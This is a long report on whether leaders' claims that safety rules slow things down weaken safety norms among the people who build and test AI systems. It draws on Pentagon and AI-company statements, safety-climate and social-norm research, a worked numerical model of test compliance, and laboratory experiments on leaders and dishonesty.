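# How leaders' claims that safety rules cost effectiveness affect norms in institutions that deploy AI

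## What leaders say about safety rules, and the terms needed to study it

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior Pentagon officials and military commanders a memorandum setting out a new strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. The Trump administration gave the Department of Defense the name Department of War in 2025.

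Leaders of armed forces, governments and companies often say that safety rules reduce speed, performance or success. This report calls such a statement a trade-off claim. A safety constraint is any rule, test, review or limit meant to prevent harm, whether it comes from law, policy or custom. Operators are the people who use AI systems in the field, such as targeting analysts or test drivers. It is an open question whether operators and the people who build these systems follow safety constraints less after leaders make trade-off claims, and if so, why.

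Hegseth's sentence cancels no test and sets no new error rate. After reading it, an engineer who tests target-recognition software for the Pentagon might run the usual two-week test and change nothing, run it but leave an awkward paragraph out of the write-up, ask for a waiver that would have seemed embarrassing before the memorandum, or drop the test. An outsider could observe only some of these responses. In the same memorandum, Hegseth also ordered monthly reporting on deployment speed and a board with power to waive requirements that no statute imposes. If the engineer later ships sooner, the cause may be the reporting or the board, and the sentence may have had little or no effect.

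### Four things a leader can do at once

A leader who thinks safety rules reduce effectiveness too much can use rhetoric, either by asserting as fact that a given rule takes time or reduces performance, or by expressing contempt for the rule or the people who defend it. The leader can also change the rule, or change budgets, staffing and promotions so that fewer people support the rule and ignoring it is better rewarded. These changes affect conduct even if the leader never mentions them.

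The right response depends on whether leaders' rhetoric can change conduct by itself or only rules and budgets can. If rhetoric is enough, a speech can do damage while every rule stays in force, and a public correction might repair some of it. Otherwise, critics would do better to examine rules and budgets than speeches.

Real cases nearly always combine the four acts. In September 2025 Hegseth addressed hundreds of generals, admirals and senior enlisted leaders at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's transcript, *Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*, contains all four. He asserted that in a risk-averse culture officers act "not to lose instead of to win". He scorned "stupid rules of engagement", the military orders that set when, where and against whom troops may use force and that must comply with the law of war. He announced ten directives and an overhaul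 of the complaints system that would end anonymous complaints. He also defended his firing of the previous chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders, promised to rework promotions, and told officers whose hearts sank at his words to resign.

Suppose that in the following year troops became quicker to open fire. It would be hard to tell which act caused the change. Hegseth's scorn seems a likely cause, because none of the directives he described in the speech touched rules of engagement, but those troops also served under commanders who had just watched their peers lose their jobs. If complaints about misconduct fell, that might mean only that complaining had become harder. The invitation to resign could also make a unit laxer without any member changing their mind, because the careful ones left. Soldiers who missed the speech could serve as a comparison, but they would be hard to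 find. *Hegseth orders troops to watch his speech decrying a 'woke' military* (Bowman, 2025) reports that he later made it compulsory viewing.

Shrinking resources can also weaken review, even when leaders say nothing against safety rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The January strategy came out only a month earlier, so it is unlikely to explain all the vacancies.

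An assertion, unlike an expression of contempt, can be false. In its own 2022 guidance, the Pentagon said that responsible AI practice would speed up adoption because users take up systems they trust, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. Whether a trade-off claim is true is a separate question from whether it weakens safety norms, since a true claim could do harm and a false one could have no effect.

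### Candid and dismissive claims

A candid trade-off claim states a drawback of a safety rule that someone could check, and treats the harm the rule prevents as a real consideration. An example is "This test delays us by two weeks and we accept that." A leader can be candid in this way and still conclude that the test should go. A dismissive claim, such as "This test is for people who do not want to win," stigmatizes whoever runs the test and gives nobody anything to check.

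In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, candidly disclosed that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reposted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no incident had forced the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was about as candid when her company held back a model that had become more persistent at finishing tasks. She said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*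 (Beaumont, 2026).

The effects of candid statements are also hard to separate from those of other changes made at the same time. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from building capabilities to safety work. If its engineers are more careful next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from the essay and how much from the reassignments.

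US Vice President JD Vance spoke dismissively about safety at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025), adding that it would be won by building. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also described the usual response at such conferences as "too self-conscious, too risk averse". "Hand-wringing" describes a kind of person without identifying any particular rule or delay. Vance partly softened the line near the end of the speech, and few of the foreign leaders and executives listening answered to him, so the speech is a poor guide to how a superior's contempt affects subordinates.

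*Not Business as Usual*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts Hegseth's language with an ordinary policy dispute. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal encouraged "courageous restraint" in the use of force. Critics attacked the policy, and General David Petraeus revised it when he took over. Such debate recurs under most administrations and is probably healthy. Hegseth's framing, by contrast, was contemptuous, and it came soon after he had removed several military lawyers.

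By this measure, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is hard to classify. It is candid in form, because he conceded that poor alignment carries risks and weighed them against other risks. But he didn't say how large any of these risks were, and a page later he headed his remarks on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism". Two engineers in the same office might therefore interpret the sentence differently.

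### Norms, climate, culture and pressure

Norms are expectations about conduct that members of a group share, whether or not they are written down. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe others in their group approve of. The two can differ. For example, a team may agree that everyone ought to run the full two-week test but know that most people stop after four days.

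When a leader mocks a safety test, staff learn directly what the leader approves of, but much less about what their colleagues do. If anything, a leader who complains that a test slows everybody down implies that everybody is running it. So a single remark could make the injunctive norm (what staff think others approve of) laxer while leaving the descriptive norm (what staff think others do) unchanged or even stronger. A study that asks only about "norms" would not separate these two effects.

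Safety climate is employees' shared perception, measured by survey, of how much safety counts when it conflicts with other goals. Griffin and Curcuruto repeat the usual textbook definition, which is broader: "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". The narrower definition is more useful because everyone favours safety when it doesn't conflict with anything else. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers receive orders and rewards, and notice omissions, that sometimes contradict each other, and try to infer the organisation's real priorities from the overall pattern. Workers give more weight to what managers do than to what they formally declare. If managers repeatedly let safety depend on whether production is on schedule, workers conclude that speed is more likely to be rewarded. Zohar (2016) gave examples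 of what a worker would want to know, such as whether a colleague was rewarded for meeting a deadline despite breaking some safety rules, and whether the production manager ignores shortcuts that save money.

On this account, a speech against a safety rule is one signal among many. Staff who see their own supervisor still insisting on the rule may discount the speech, much as they discount posters in favour of safety. For this reason, Zohar and Luria separate the climate created by senior management from that created by the immediate supervisor. A supervisor who tells a crew to ignore certain procedures whenever work falls behind creates a local climate that conflicts with company policy, and another crew's climate may be quite different. Zohar and Luria also distinguish the level of a climate (how highly safety ranks) from its strength (how far employees agree about that). A contradictory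 message from senior management could lower the strength while barely changing the average level.

Safety culture is broader than safety climate and includes the habits, meanings and power relations that shape how an organisation handles danger. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, use a common distinction in which climate is what employees perceive the organisation to expect, while culture consists of shared motives, identities and values. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) treats climate as one component of culture, as employees perceive it at a particular moment. A leader's speech would probably change climate within weeks and culture slowly, if at all, though a wave of firings might change culture faster.

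Production pressure is pressure to deliver faster or cheaper, whether or not anyone openly attacks safety. Dov Zohar remarked in Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety* that a company may hang a safety statement on the wall while workers hear about, and are held accountable for, how much and how fast they produce. A fixed launch date can lead an engineer to cut a test even if no leader has criticized safety rules. Production pressure also makes the effect of leaders' speeches hard to measure, because leaders tend to complain about rules when they are in a hurry. The hurry may cause both the complaint and the safety lapse, in which case the two will occur together even if the complaint had no effect.

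### Compliance, attitudes and harm

Compliance is whether people do what a constraint requires, and attitude is what they think of the constraint. Harm is an eventual bad outcome for someone, such as a civilian death or a crash. People often confuse the three when they argue about leaders' rhetoric.

A survey could find that respect for a rule fell after a speech without showing whether anyone broke the rule. A soldier may think a rule of engagement is idiotic but obey it for fear of a court martial, and an engineer may believe in testing but skip it the night before a deadline.

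Compliance with safety rules also does not guarantee that a system is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI. It distinguishes hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss, from the losses themselves, and stresses that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended. It also warns of symbolic compliance, where staff carry out risk reviews for their own sake without reducing risk. Good attitudes do not guarantee safety either. In one of the paper's examples, developers who worried explicitly about bias built a model to direct care to high-risk patients, and used past spending on each patient as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The model underestimated the needs of Black patients in the United States because far less is spent on them for equivalent conditions.

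People can also break a safety rule for years before anybody gets hurt, because most safety rules guard against rare events. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that military AI projects do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines. This is a finding about compliance. The article gives no count of people harmed and does not establish that any leader's words were the reason.

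### What each kind of evidence could establish

No single method covers the whole path from a leader's sentence to an injured person. Six kinds of evidence cover parts of it.

- Theory can identify plausible routes from words to conduct and say what each predicts, for instance that a supervisor's reaction should matter more than a distant superior's speech. It cannot say how large any effect is.
- Experiments can hold rules and budgets fixed and vary only the words, which makes them the cleanest way to separate rhetoric from the other acts. The price is realism. A volunteer who reads a made-up memo for ten minutes has no career riding on the answer.
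- Surveys of workplaces reach real employees in large numbers, but the direction of cause is often unclear. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, took up this problem for climate and accidents in the chemical industry: a poor climate may come before accidents, or accidents may sour the climate. Following the same sites over time helps with the order of events and does less about hidden causes such as production pressure.
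- Studies of soldiers and commanders come closest to operators who decide about lethal force. Nobody assigns units to commanders or battles at random, however, and hard fighting could produce both harsher talk and more violations.
- Accident investigators can often compel testimony and read internal documents, so they can sometimes trace a decision at the top down to the check that nobody carried out. They start from disasters. Organisations whose leaders said the same things and had no accident rarely get an inquiry, which makes it hard to know how often such talk ends badly.
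- The record of AI institutions concerns the right people and the right systems, and researchers can date the speeches, rule changes and departures in it. The cases are few and recent, and in most of them the leader changed the rules or the staff in the same months as making the speech.

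## How a leader's words could change what staff do

Suppose the Pentagon engineer's two-week test is optional, and a senior official has just told the whole department that such tests are for people who don't want to win. The speech changes no rule, but it could still lead the engineer to skip the test next month. For example, it might change the likely punishment, the engineer's beliefs about colleagues, the engineer's own conscience, or who still works in the office. Each of these changes would show up differently in the test records.

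The simplest possibility is that the official persuades the engineer that the test finds nothing important. This should happen most when staff think the speaker knows the danger better than they do. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* describes pilots who flew by sight into bad weather because a more experienced colleague had gone. One said of the chief pilot, "I figured if he can do it–I can do it." If persuasion is at work, a remark by the head of testing should reduce testing more than the same remark by a politician. Publishing a count of the faults the test has caught should also reverse much of the reduction.

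### Punishment and priorities

People follow many norms partly because they expect to be penalized for breaking them. *How safe is too safe?*, a review of research on psychological safety (the sense in a team that members can speak up without being punished), argues that adherence to team norms can weaken when the social penalty for violating them falls. It cites evidence that teams with a utilitarian outlook on ethics behaved less ethically the safer their members felt. That evidence does not concern leaders' speeches, but a speech could reduce the same penalty. An engineer who hears an official scorn a safety test may conclude that no manager will now object if it is skipped.

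If this account is right, testing should fall within weeks. The drop should be largest for tests that depend on managers' goodwill and very small for tests that a statute requires. Testing should recover once someone visibly gets into trouble. All of this could happen without any change in engineers' private opinions of the tests.

A distant official may have little influence on the punishment engineers expect for skipping a test if their supervisor still criticizes them for it. Zohar and Luria point out that pay rises and transfers are delayed and uncertain, while a supervisor's praise or criticism comes every day, and that people give too much weight to frequent and immediate consequences.

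Staff trying to work out their employer's real priorities look mostly at situations where safety and productivity conflict, according to *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014). Most companies officially put safety first, but many have a lasting gap between stated policy and daily practice, known as decoupling. A leader who says that safety rules reduce effectiveness departs from the usual official message, so staff may find the claim more informative than another promise about safety. But in an office that has neglected tests for years, the same claim only makes the official message match what everyone already does.

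If staff infer priorities in this way, the date of the speech matters less than what happens the next time a test would delay a launch. Testing should decline if the launch goes ahead without the test, but not if the launch is delayed. A researcher would need records of such decisions to see the effect.

### What colleagues do and approve of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of norms. In this account, people prefer to follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. The first belief concerns the descriptive norm and the second the injunctive norm. Both are separate from what a person privately thinks is right, which can be a poor guide to how they act. In a 1969 study of discrimination that the encyclopedia cites, people's behaviour depended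 mainly on what they believed society expected of them.

Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, observe that people's perceptions of norms rarely match actual rates of behaviour, because people draw on a few selected sources. One source is signals from institutions, such as a leader's speech. Because the speech is public, each engineer knows that the others heard it. Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) model people who have private convictions but also want to conform. In their model, people who are unsure of one another's motives give public information extra weight because it helps them match what everyone else will do. An engineer could therefore think the speech was nonsense and still test less because they expect their colleagues to. A broadcast speech should then have more effect than the same words spoken to each engineer in private, and engineers'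 beliefs about their colleagues should change before their opinions of testing do.

A leader may not be able to change the descriptive norm much. Dannals, Reit and Miller (2020), in *From whom do we learn group norms?*, found that people who want to know what a team actually does prefer to ask its junior members, and that they assume juniors pay closer attention. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe perceived norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see around them. They treat household energy use as an exception. Letters comparing a home's consumption with its neighbours' reduce consumption, and Prentice and Paluck think this works because neighbours cannot see one another's meters. By the same reasoning, a leader's speech should have more effect on engineers who test alone than on those who share a laboratory.

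A speech could also reveal doubts that staff already had. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, attributed the sudden collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 to the gap between people's private and public preferences. People who despised the government hid it, so everyone misjudged how many of them there were, and opposition could grow explosively once enough of them lost their fear. Staff can hide their opinions too. In the Tuck School of Business' *How We Adjust Our Behavior to What Is Perceived as Normal*, Jennifer Dannals says that many people do not act on their private beliefs because they think the group's average belief is different. If most engineers privately think the two-week test is a waste of time, but each assumes the others believe in it, all of them may keep running it until an official says what they were thinking. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*,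 reports recent conversations in which people said they had never liked diversity programmes but "couldn't say so until now".

This mechanism would produce a large and sudden fall in testing with no change in private opinion. It is hard to test because Kuran's theory implies that such shifts will keep surprising people, but a confidential survey from before the speech could show whether the doubters existed. The mechanism can also favour safety. Prentice and Paluck describe an intervention in which students talked openly about campus drinking and discovered that many of their peers disliked excessive drinking. Heavy drinking fell, especially among students who were easily influenced by others. Engineers who privately value their test might similarly discover that many colleagues do too, if the official's speech gets them talking.

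### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how fear of punishment and imitation combine. An engineer runs an optional test if

*pS* + *kx* ≥ *c*

Here *p* is the engineer's estimate of the chance that a manager will punish skipping the test, and *S* is the size of the penalty. The share of colleagues who test is *x*, and *k* is the weight the engineer gives to their example. The burden of testing on the engineer, in hours and tedium, is *c*. This burden is spread evenly across engineers from 0 to 10, so when the left side equals 8, the test is worth running for 80% of them.

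Let *S* be 4, *k* be 6 and *p* be 0.8. If 80% of engineers test, the left side is 3.2 + 4.8 = 8, so 80% go on testing and the level is stable. If testing dropped to 50%, the left side would be 6.2, so 62% would test in the next round, and the share would climb back to 80%.

Now a speech lowers *p* to 0.6. At first everyone still sees 80% of colleagues testing, so the left side is 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2 and testing falls to 72%. Once the engineers notice the fall, *x* is 0.72 and the left side drops to about 6.7, so 67% test. The share then falls to 64% and eventually settles at 60%, where 2.4 + 3.6 = 6. Reduced fear of punishment accounts for 8 points of the fall and imitation for the other 12, so a researcher who measured only the first response would find less than half of the eventual effect. The stable share is *pS*/(10 − *k*), so a given drop in *p* reduces testing more when *k*, the weight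 that engineers give to one another's example, is larger.

Restoring *p* to 0.8 reverses the decline. With 60% of engineers testing, the left side becomes 3.2 + 3.6 = 6.8, so 68% test, then 73%, and eventually 80%. Recovery is complete because costs are spread evenly across engineers, so at every level some are almost willing to test, and each small increase brings in a few more.

Costs may instead bunch together. In an office of 100 engineers, for example, 20 might have a cost of 1, 70 a cost of 8 and 10 a cost of 10. With *p* at 0.8 and 90 engineers testing, the left side is 3.2 + 5.4 = 8.6, which is enough for the group of 70, so testing stays at 90%. But 20% is also stable, because if only 20 test, the left side is 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4, which is too low for anyone else to join. The office's history determines which of the two levels it is at.

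If a speech now lowers *p* to 0.6, the left side falls from 8.6 to 7.8, just below 8. All 70 stop, and testing drops to 20%. Restoring *p* to 0.8 raises the left side only to 4.4, and even certain punishment would raise it only to 5.2. Management would have to more than double the penalty or get at least 80 engineers testing at the same time, perhaps by making the test compulsory for a while. A slightly milder speech that lowered *p* only to 0.7 would have left the left side at 8.2 and changed nothing, so an office that doesn't react to one speech can still stop most of its testing after the next.

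False beliefs about colleagues also have different effects in the two offices. Suppose *p* stays at 0.8 but the speech convinces engineers that fewer of their colleagues now test. Where costs are spread evenly, a belief that only 60% test reduces testing to 68%, and the share then recovers as engineers see the truth. Where costs are bunched, a belief that only 75% test makes the left side 7.7. The 70 then stop testing, so by the time anyone checks, fewer engineers really do test.

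### Conscience

The engineer in the model doesn't consider whether anybody could get hurt, but real engineers do. The psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement concerns how people stop considering it. *Adverse Moral Selection* (Nikolic, 2026), a paper about hospital staff, defines moral disengagement as selectively switching off self-censure, so that ordinarily conscientious people can take part in harm without distress. A leader can make this easier by supplying a worthy purpose, such as winning a race, and by seeming to take responsibility for the result. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment could do both, because it makes skipping a test sound prudent and comes from the head of the department.

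Researchers could not tell from test logs alone whether engineers skip tests because they are morally disengaged or because they fear punishment less, but they might learn this from interviews. An engineer who expects to get away with skipping a test still regards it as a lapse, whereas a morally disengaged engineer cites the mission or orders and feels little guilt. Restoring the old punishments would get the first engineer testing again, but might not restore the second engineer's concern about the test's purpose.

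### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Safety can also decline without a leader saying anything. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as a search for workable methods within limits. Staff keep trying small, somewhat random variations and tend to keep whatever saves effort, while managers press for whatever saves money. Together these pressures very likely move the work toward the limit of what is safe. People rarely follow instructions to the letter even in normal times, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule.

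Layers of protection hide the movement because skipping one of several checks against the same accident has no visible effect. Whether skipping it is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have skipped. The Pentagon engineer might safely drop a test for years because a later reviewer catches the errors, but dropping it becomes dangerous once the reviewer starts cutting corners too.

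Safety campaigns work against the drift toward unsafe practice, but Rasmussen argues that they work only while they continue. If he is right, a leader's claim that safety rules reduce effectiveness matters mainly because it ends the campaign, and a leader who simply stopped mentioning safety might do nearly as much damage. Records should then show a slow decline in safe practice that began before the leader spoke and steepened afterward, with no sharp break. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this drift in a computer simulation, including what Rasmussen called "flirting with the margin". Because the simulation was built from his description, it can show that the description is internally consistent, but not how often real organisations behave that way.

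The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance explains why the people involved may not notice their standards slipping. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, recounts that engineers had originally expected no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would back up the first, and accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for the next. Each step looked routine, and over the years they accepted more and more damage as normal.

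Vaughan found that NASA's managers followed every launch decision rule, while the hardware deviated from what the engineers had predicted. People now often use her term, "normalization of deviance", for repeated rule-breaking that has come to seem acceptable because nothing went wrong. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it by departures from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols". As at NASA, the Pentagon engineer could follow the rules, running the full two-week test every time, and still gradually accept worse results. A count of completed tests would not show this, so a researcher would have to compare the error rates that engineers accepted in successive years and read the reasons they gave.

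Vaughan holds top officials partly responsible, but mainly for their bargains and budgets. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so funding came to depend on the launch schedule. She writes of the engineers, "No one had to tell them the schedule was important; they knew." A speech adds little when production pressure is that obvious. In other cases, a superior's instruction can start a change in norms. The review of pilots' risk-taking describes crews who were told to take off and see how bad the weather was. When nothing went wrong, the practice could become what the group expected.

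Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process, because each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They contrast normalisation with the "amoral calculator" view, in which decision-makers knowingly trade safety for other benefits. The engineer in the worked example is a mild sort of calculator and responds to punishment, but an engineer who no longer notices that the test is missing will not. The paper's historical evidence comes from three famous disasters, and the authors acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends badly.

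Newcomers can therefore be expected to notice problems that established staff have stopped seeing. In the hospital interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a staff member recalled a clinician who had come from elsewhere, found the process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose, and said that after a while you just accept it.

### People who leave or fall silent

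A norm can also weaken when the people who uphold it leave. Nikolic argues that clinicians who feel answerable for a bad outcome accumulate distress, which eventually drives them to leave or numbs them. The colleagues who remain feel less, and they gain seniority and set the local standards. Nikolic presents this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by measuring distress in several clinical units and following the staff for two or three years. The test would check whether the most distressed leave at higher rates and whether moral sensitivity falls with length of service, since ordinary turnover would produce neither pattern.

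A leader who drives out the most committed fifth of engineers in the bunched office above could end testing there without changing the mind of anyone who stays. Suppose the 20 engineers with a cost of 1 resign and management replaces them with 20 whose cost is 10. Punishment has not changed, and *p* is still 0.8. But with only 70 of 100 engineers testing, the left side is 7.4, which is too little to keep those 70 testing, so testing falls to zero.

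Cautious people may also stay and stop objecting. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* argues that employees talk more openly about safety where the safety climate is good. In the hospital interviews, staff were unsure whether to raise a problem that everyone around them treated as normal. When staff stay silent, others hear no objection and wrongly assume that everybody agrees. If this happens after a leader's speech, staff should report fewer problems while outside inspectors find no fewer, and the leader could easily present the drop in reports as an improvement.

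### Why a speech might change nothing

Some engineers test because they think a proper engineer tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sociologist Talcott Parsons's older theory that people internalise norms so thoroughly that neither punishment nor other people's conduct affects them. Engineers who had internalised testing in this way would ignore the speech. The encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that many norms work like this, since people often act against their stated convictions and pick up new norms quickly when they change groups. Professional identity also protects only what the profession values. NASA's engineers prided themselves on rigorous quantitative argument, and Vaughan found that this pride made it harder for them to act on a hunch that something was wrong.

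Supervisors can block the effect of a leader's message. Zohar and Luria's survey data suggest that an organisation's climate affects safety behaviour only through the climate of the immediate work group. In the model with evenly spread costs, if some supervisors keep *p* at 0.8 while others let it fall to 0.6, and engineers watch only their own team, the strict teams stay at 80% and the lax ones fall to 60%. The speech is therefore likely to widen the differences between teams. Detailed procedures would narrow them by leaving supervisors less discretion, including to act on a leader's contempt for the rules.

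Staff may also discount the speech as politics. Officials who have served several administrations know that a politician's remarks may be meant for voters or foreign rivals, and they may wait for an order. Zohar and Polachek argue that workers accept a change in priorities as real only after seeing it repeatedly in daily exchanges. A single formal speech does not provide that repetition. The publicity that makes a speech powerful can also weaken it, because engineers who expect their colleagues to ignore it may conform by ignoring it too. On this view, a single speech should have a brief effect or none, while repeated remarks from someone who controls promotions should have more.

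Finally, staff who dislike the speaker may test more carefully out of defiance. Prentice and Paluck note that group members sometimes "conform to resistance". In the evenly spread model, suppose the speech lowers *p* to 0.6 but also makes engineers admire colleagues who keep testing, so that *k* rises from 6 to 7. The stable share is then 2.4/3, or 80%, the same as before the speech. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the speech had no effect. Comparing engineers who trust the speaker with those who don't might show that testing fell in the first group and rose in the second.

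## Experiments and measured responses to real speeches

Outside a laboratory, a leader who scorns a safety rule usually also controls pay and promotion, and the organisation may have chosen that leader because it already disliked the rule. d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, avoided both problems by creating small firms in a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and choosing their leaders at random. The rule that the 320 participants could break concerned honesty, but it resembled many safety constraints because following it cost the firm money, breaking it harmed people outside the firm, and nobody could prove who had broken it.

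### Messages and bonuses in laboratory firms

Each firm had a leader and three workers. In every round the workers privately rolled a die and reported the result, and higher numbers earned the firm more. Nobody could tell whether an individual worker had lied, but honest reports average 3.5 over many rolls, so the researchers could measure how much a group lied.

Five firms competed for a prize that was divided in proportion to their average reports. The prize was 1,250 units if the overall average was 3.5 or less, and it shrank by 300 units for every point above that. If every firm reports an honest 3.5, each gets 250 units. If one firm reports 6 while the rest stay honest, the average rises to 4 and the prize falls to 1,100. The lying firm then gets 330 units and each of the others about 193. If all five report 6, the prize is only 500 and each firm gets 100. Each firm therefore earns more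 by lying whatever the others do, but they all earn less when everyone lies than when everyone is honest.

The firms played ten rounds under one of four arrangements, with 20 firms in each:

- The leader only watched.
- The leader had 90 seconds before each round to write to the workers, who could not reply.
- The leader saw what each worker had reported and then divided 45% of the firm's profit among them.
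- The leader could do both.

Every leader took a fixed quarter of the profit, and so gained from the workers' lies.

Workers whose leader only watched reported about 4.3 on average, so some lied without any encouragement. Letting leaders write messages raised reports by an estimated 0.75 points. Letting them divide the bonus had no detectable effect (−0.1), and adding bonuses to messages made no significant difference. The 0.75 estimate comes from a statistical model that accounts for reports being capped at six, so it measures the shift in workers' underlying inclination to report high numbers. The average number they reported rose by less.

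The standard error of that estimate implies a range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 points. This range is probably too narrow, because each arrangement had only four sessions and the firms within a session could influence one another. Everyone learned after each round how the other firms had reported, so one brazen firm could affect the rest.

Messages made almost no difference at the start, but the gap then widened by about 0.14 points a round, to about 1.4 points by the tenth. People may need to hear a message several times before they act on it. But leaders also asked for high numbers more often in later rounds, so stronger messages could also explain the widening gap.

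In the firms with messages but no bonuses, leaders could not fine anyone and no one could check a die roll, so reduced fear of punishment cannot explain the extra lying. This matches an office in the engineers example where *pS* was already close to zero. Workers could see one another's reports, and the slow build-up of lying is consistent with imitation. Some workers may also have been unsure what the game was about and learned from the leader's message that it was about winning.

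### What leaders wrote, and how they paid

The messages increased lying largely because of what leaders chose to write. Leaders encouraged high numbers 71% of the time and honesty or low numbers 31% of the time, sometimes both at once. Three coders sorted the messages by type, and d'Adda and colleagues estimated how workers' reports differed in rounds when each type appeared.

| What the leader's message did | Estimated difference in reports |
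|---|---|
| Asked for high numbers | +0.91 |
| Asked for low numbers | −1.31 |
| Appealed to dishonesty | +0.63 |
| Appealed to honesty | −0.72 |
| Mentioned a reward for high numbers | +0.93 |
| Mentioned a reward for low numbers | −2.98 |
| Praised earlier high numbers | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Praised earlier low numbers | −0.39 (not significant) |

These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison between arrangements, because nobody assigned the messages at random. A leader with scrupulous workers may write differently from one whose workers already lie freely, and adjusting for the previous round's reports only partly corrects for this. The estimates suggest that asking for honesty works at least as well as asking for lies, though leaders asked for honesty less often.

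A trade-off claim such as "this test delays us by two weeks" fits none of the eight types. A leader who says this isn't requesting anything or praising anyone, so workers would have to infer what the leader wants. The experiment is therefore better evidence about managers who tell staff to improve the numbers than about managers who complain about a rule.

The working paper concluded that what leaders say matters more than what they pay. But the leaders in the experiment hardly used the bonus to reward lying. The correlation between a worker's report and the worker's share of the bonus averaged about 0.1, on a scale from −1 to +1. Where leaders did pay more for high numbers, reports rose. The experiment therefore shows that these leaders encouraged lying more with words than with money, but not that money has less influence. A company that pays its engineers for meeting launch dates, by contrast,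 is already using bonuses to reward launching on time. When d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017) published the final version under the same title, their abstract said that both statements and incentives had an effect and did not rank them.

The choice of leader also made a difference. Before forming the firms, the researchers had everyone roll a die alone for their own profit, and 37.5% reported a six. Honest reporting would have produced about 17%, so more than half of those who reported a six were probably lying. Workers whose active leader had reported a six reported an average roll of 4.82, against 4.54 for workers under other active leaders. The workers never learned what their leader had reported earlier, so the leader could influence them only through messages and bonuses. When the leader only watched, the two groups of workers reported almost the same averages (4.25 and 4.29).

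In a second experiment, d'Adda and colleagues removed the direct competition between firms and found the same relationships, but weaker. This suggests that staff are easier to influence when they really are in a race. Hegseth and Vance both justified dropping safety rules by pointing to a race. But the experiment varied the competition itself, and a leader who only talks about a race might have a smaller effect or none.

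After the last round of the 2013 experiment, participants rated how acceptable it was to inflate a die roll. They earned extra if their rating matched another participant's, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others approved of, the injunctive norm. Participants under any kind of active leader rated lying as more acceptable than those whose leader only watched. This was true even in firms where leaders could only divide the bonus. Workers in those firms lied no more than the comparison group, so a laxer perceived norm was evidently not enough to produce more lying. Because the ratings came at the end, people who had spent ten rounds lying may have been excusing themselves.

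### Leaders who let others check them

Leaders also influence staff by what they visibly do. Amore, Garofalo and Guerra (2022), in *How Leaders Influence (un)Ethical Behaviors Within Organizations*, adapted the laboratory firms to study this with 240 students at the University of Valencia. Before each roll, participants chose between a virtual die, whose result the computer recorded, and a physical die, whose result they reported themselves. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides between letting outsiders test a model and publishing its own test results.

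Workers saw their leader's choice before making their own. Some leaders chose freely between the two methods, and the researchers imposed a method on the rest. Half the leaders also controlled how much each worker earned. Lying in this version harmed only the experimenters, who lost money.

About 80% of participants preferred to report their own rolls when acting alone, and leaders with a free choice did so on 173 of 200 occasions. The odds that a worker would choose the computer roughly doubled when the leader had freely chosen it, but workers' choices did not change detectably when the researchers imposed it on the leader. If this carries over to AI companies, a delay that a chief executive chooses, such as the one Amodei announced at Anthropic, might influence staff more than the same delay required by law.

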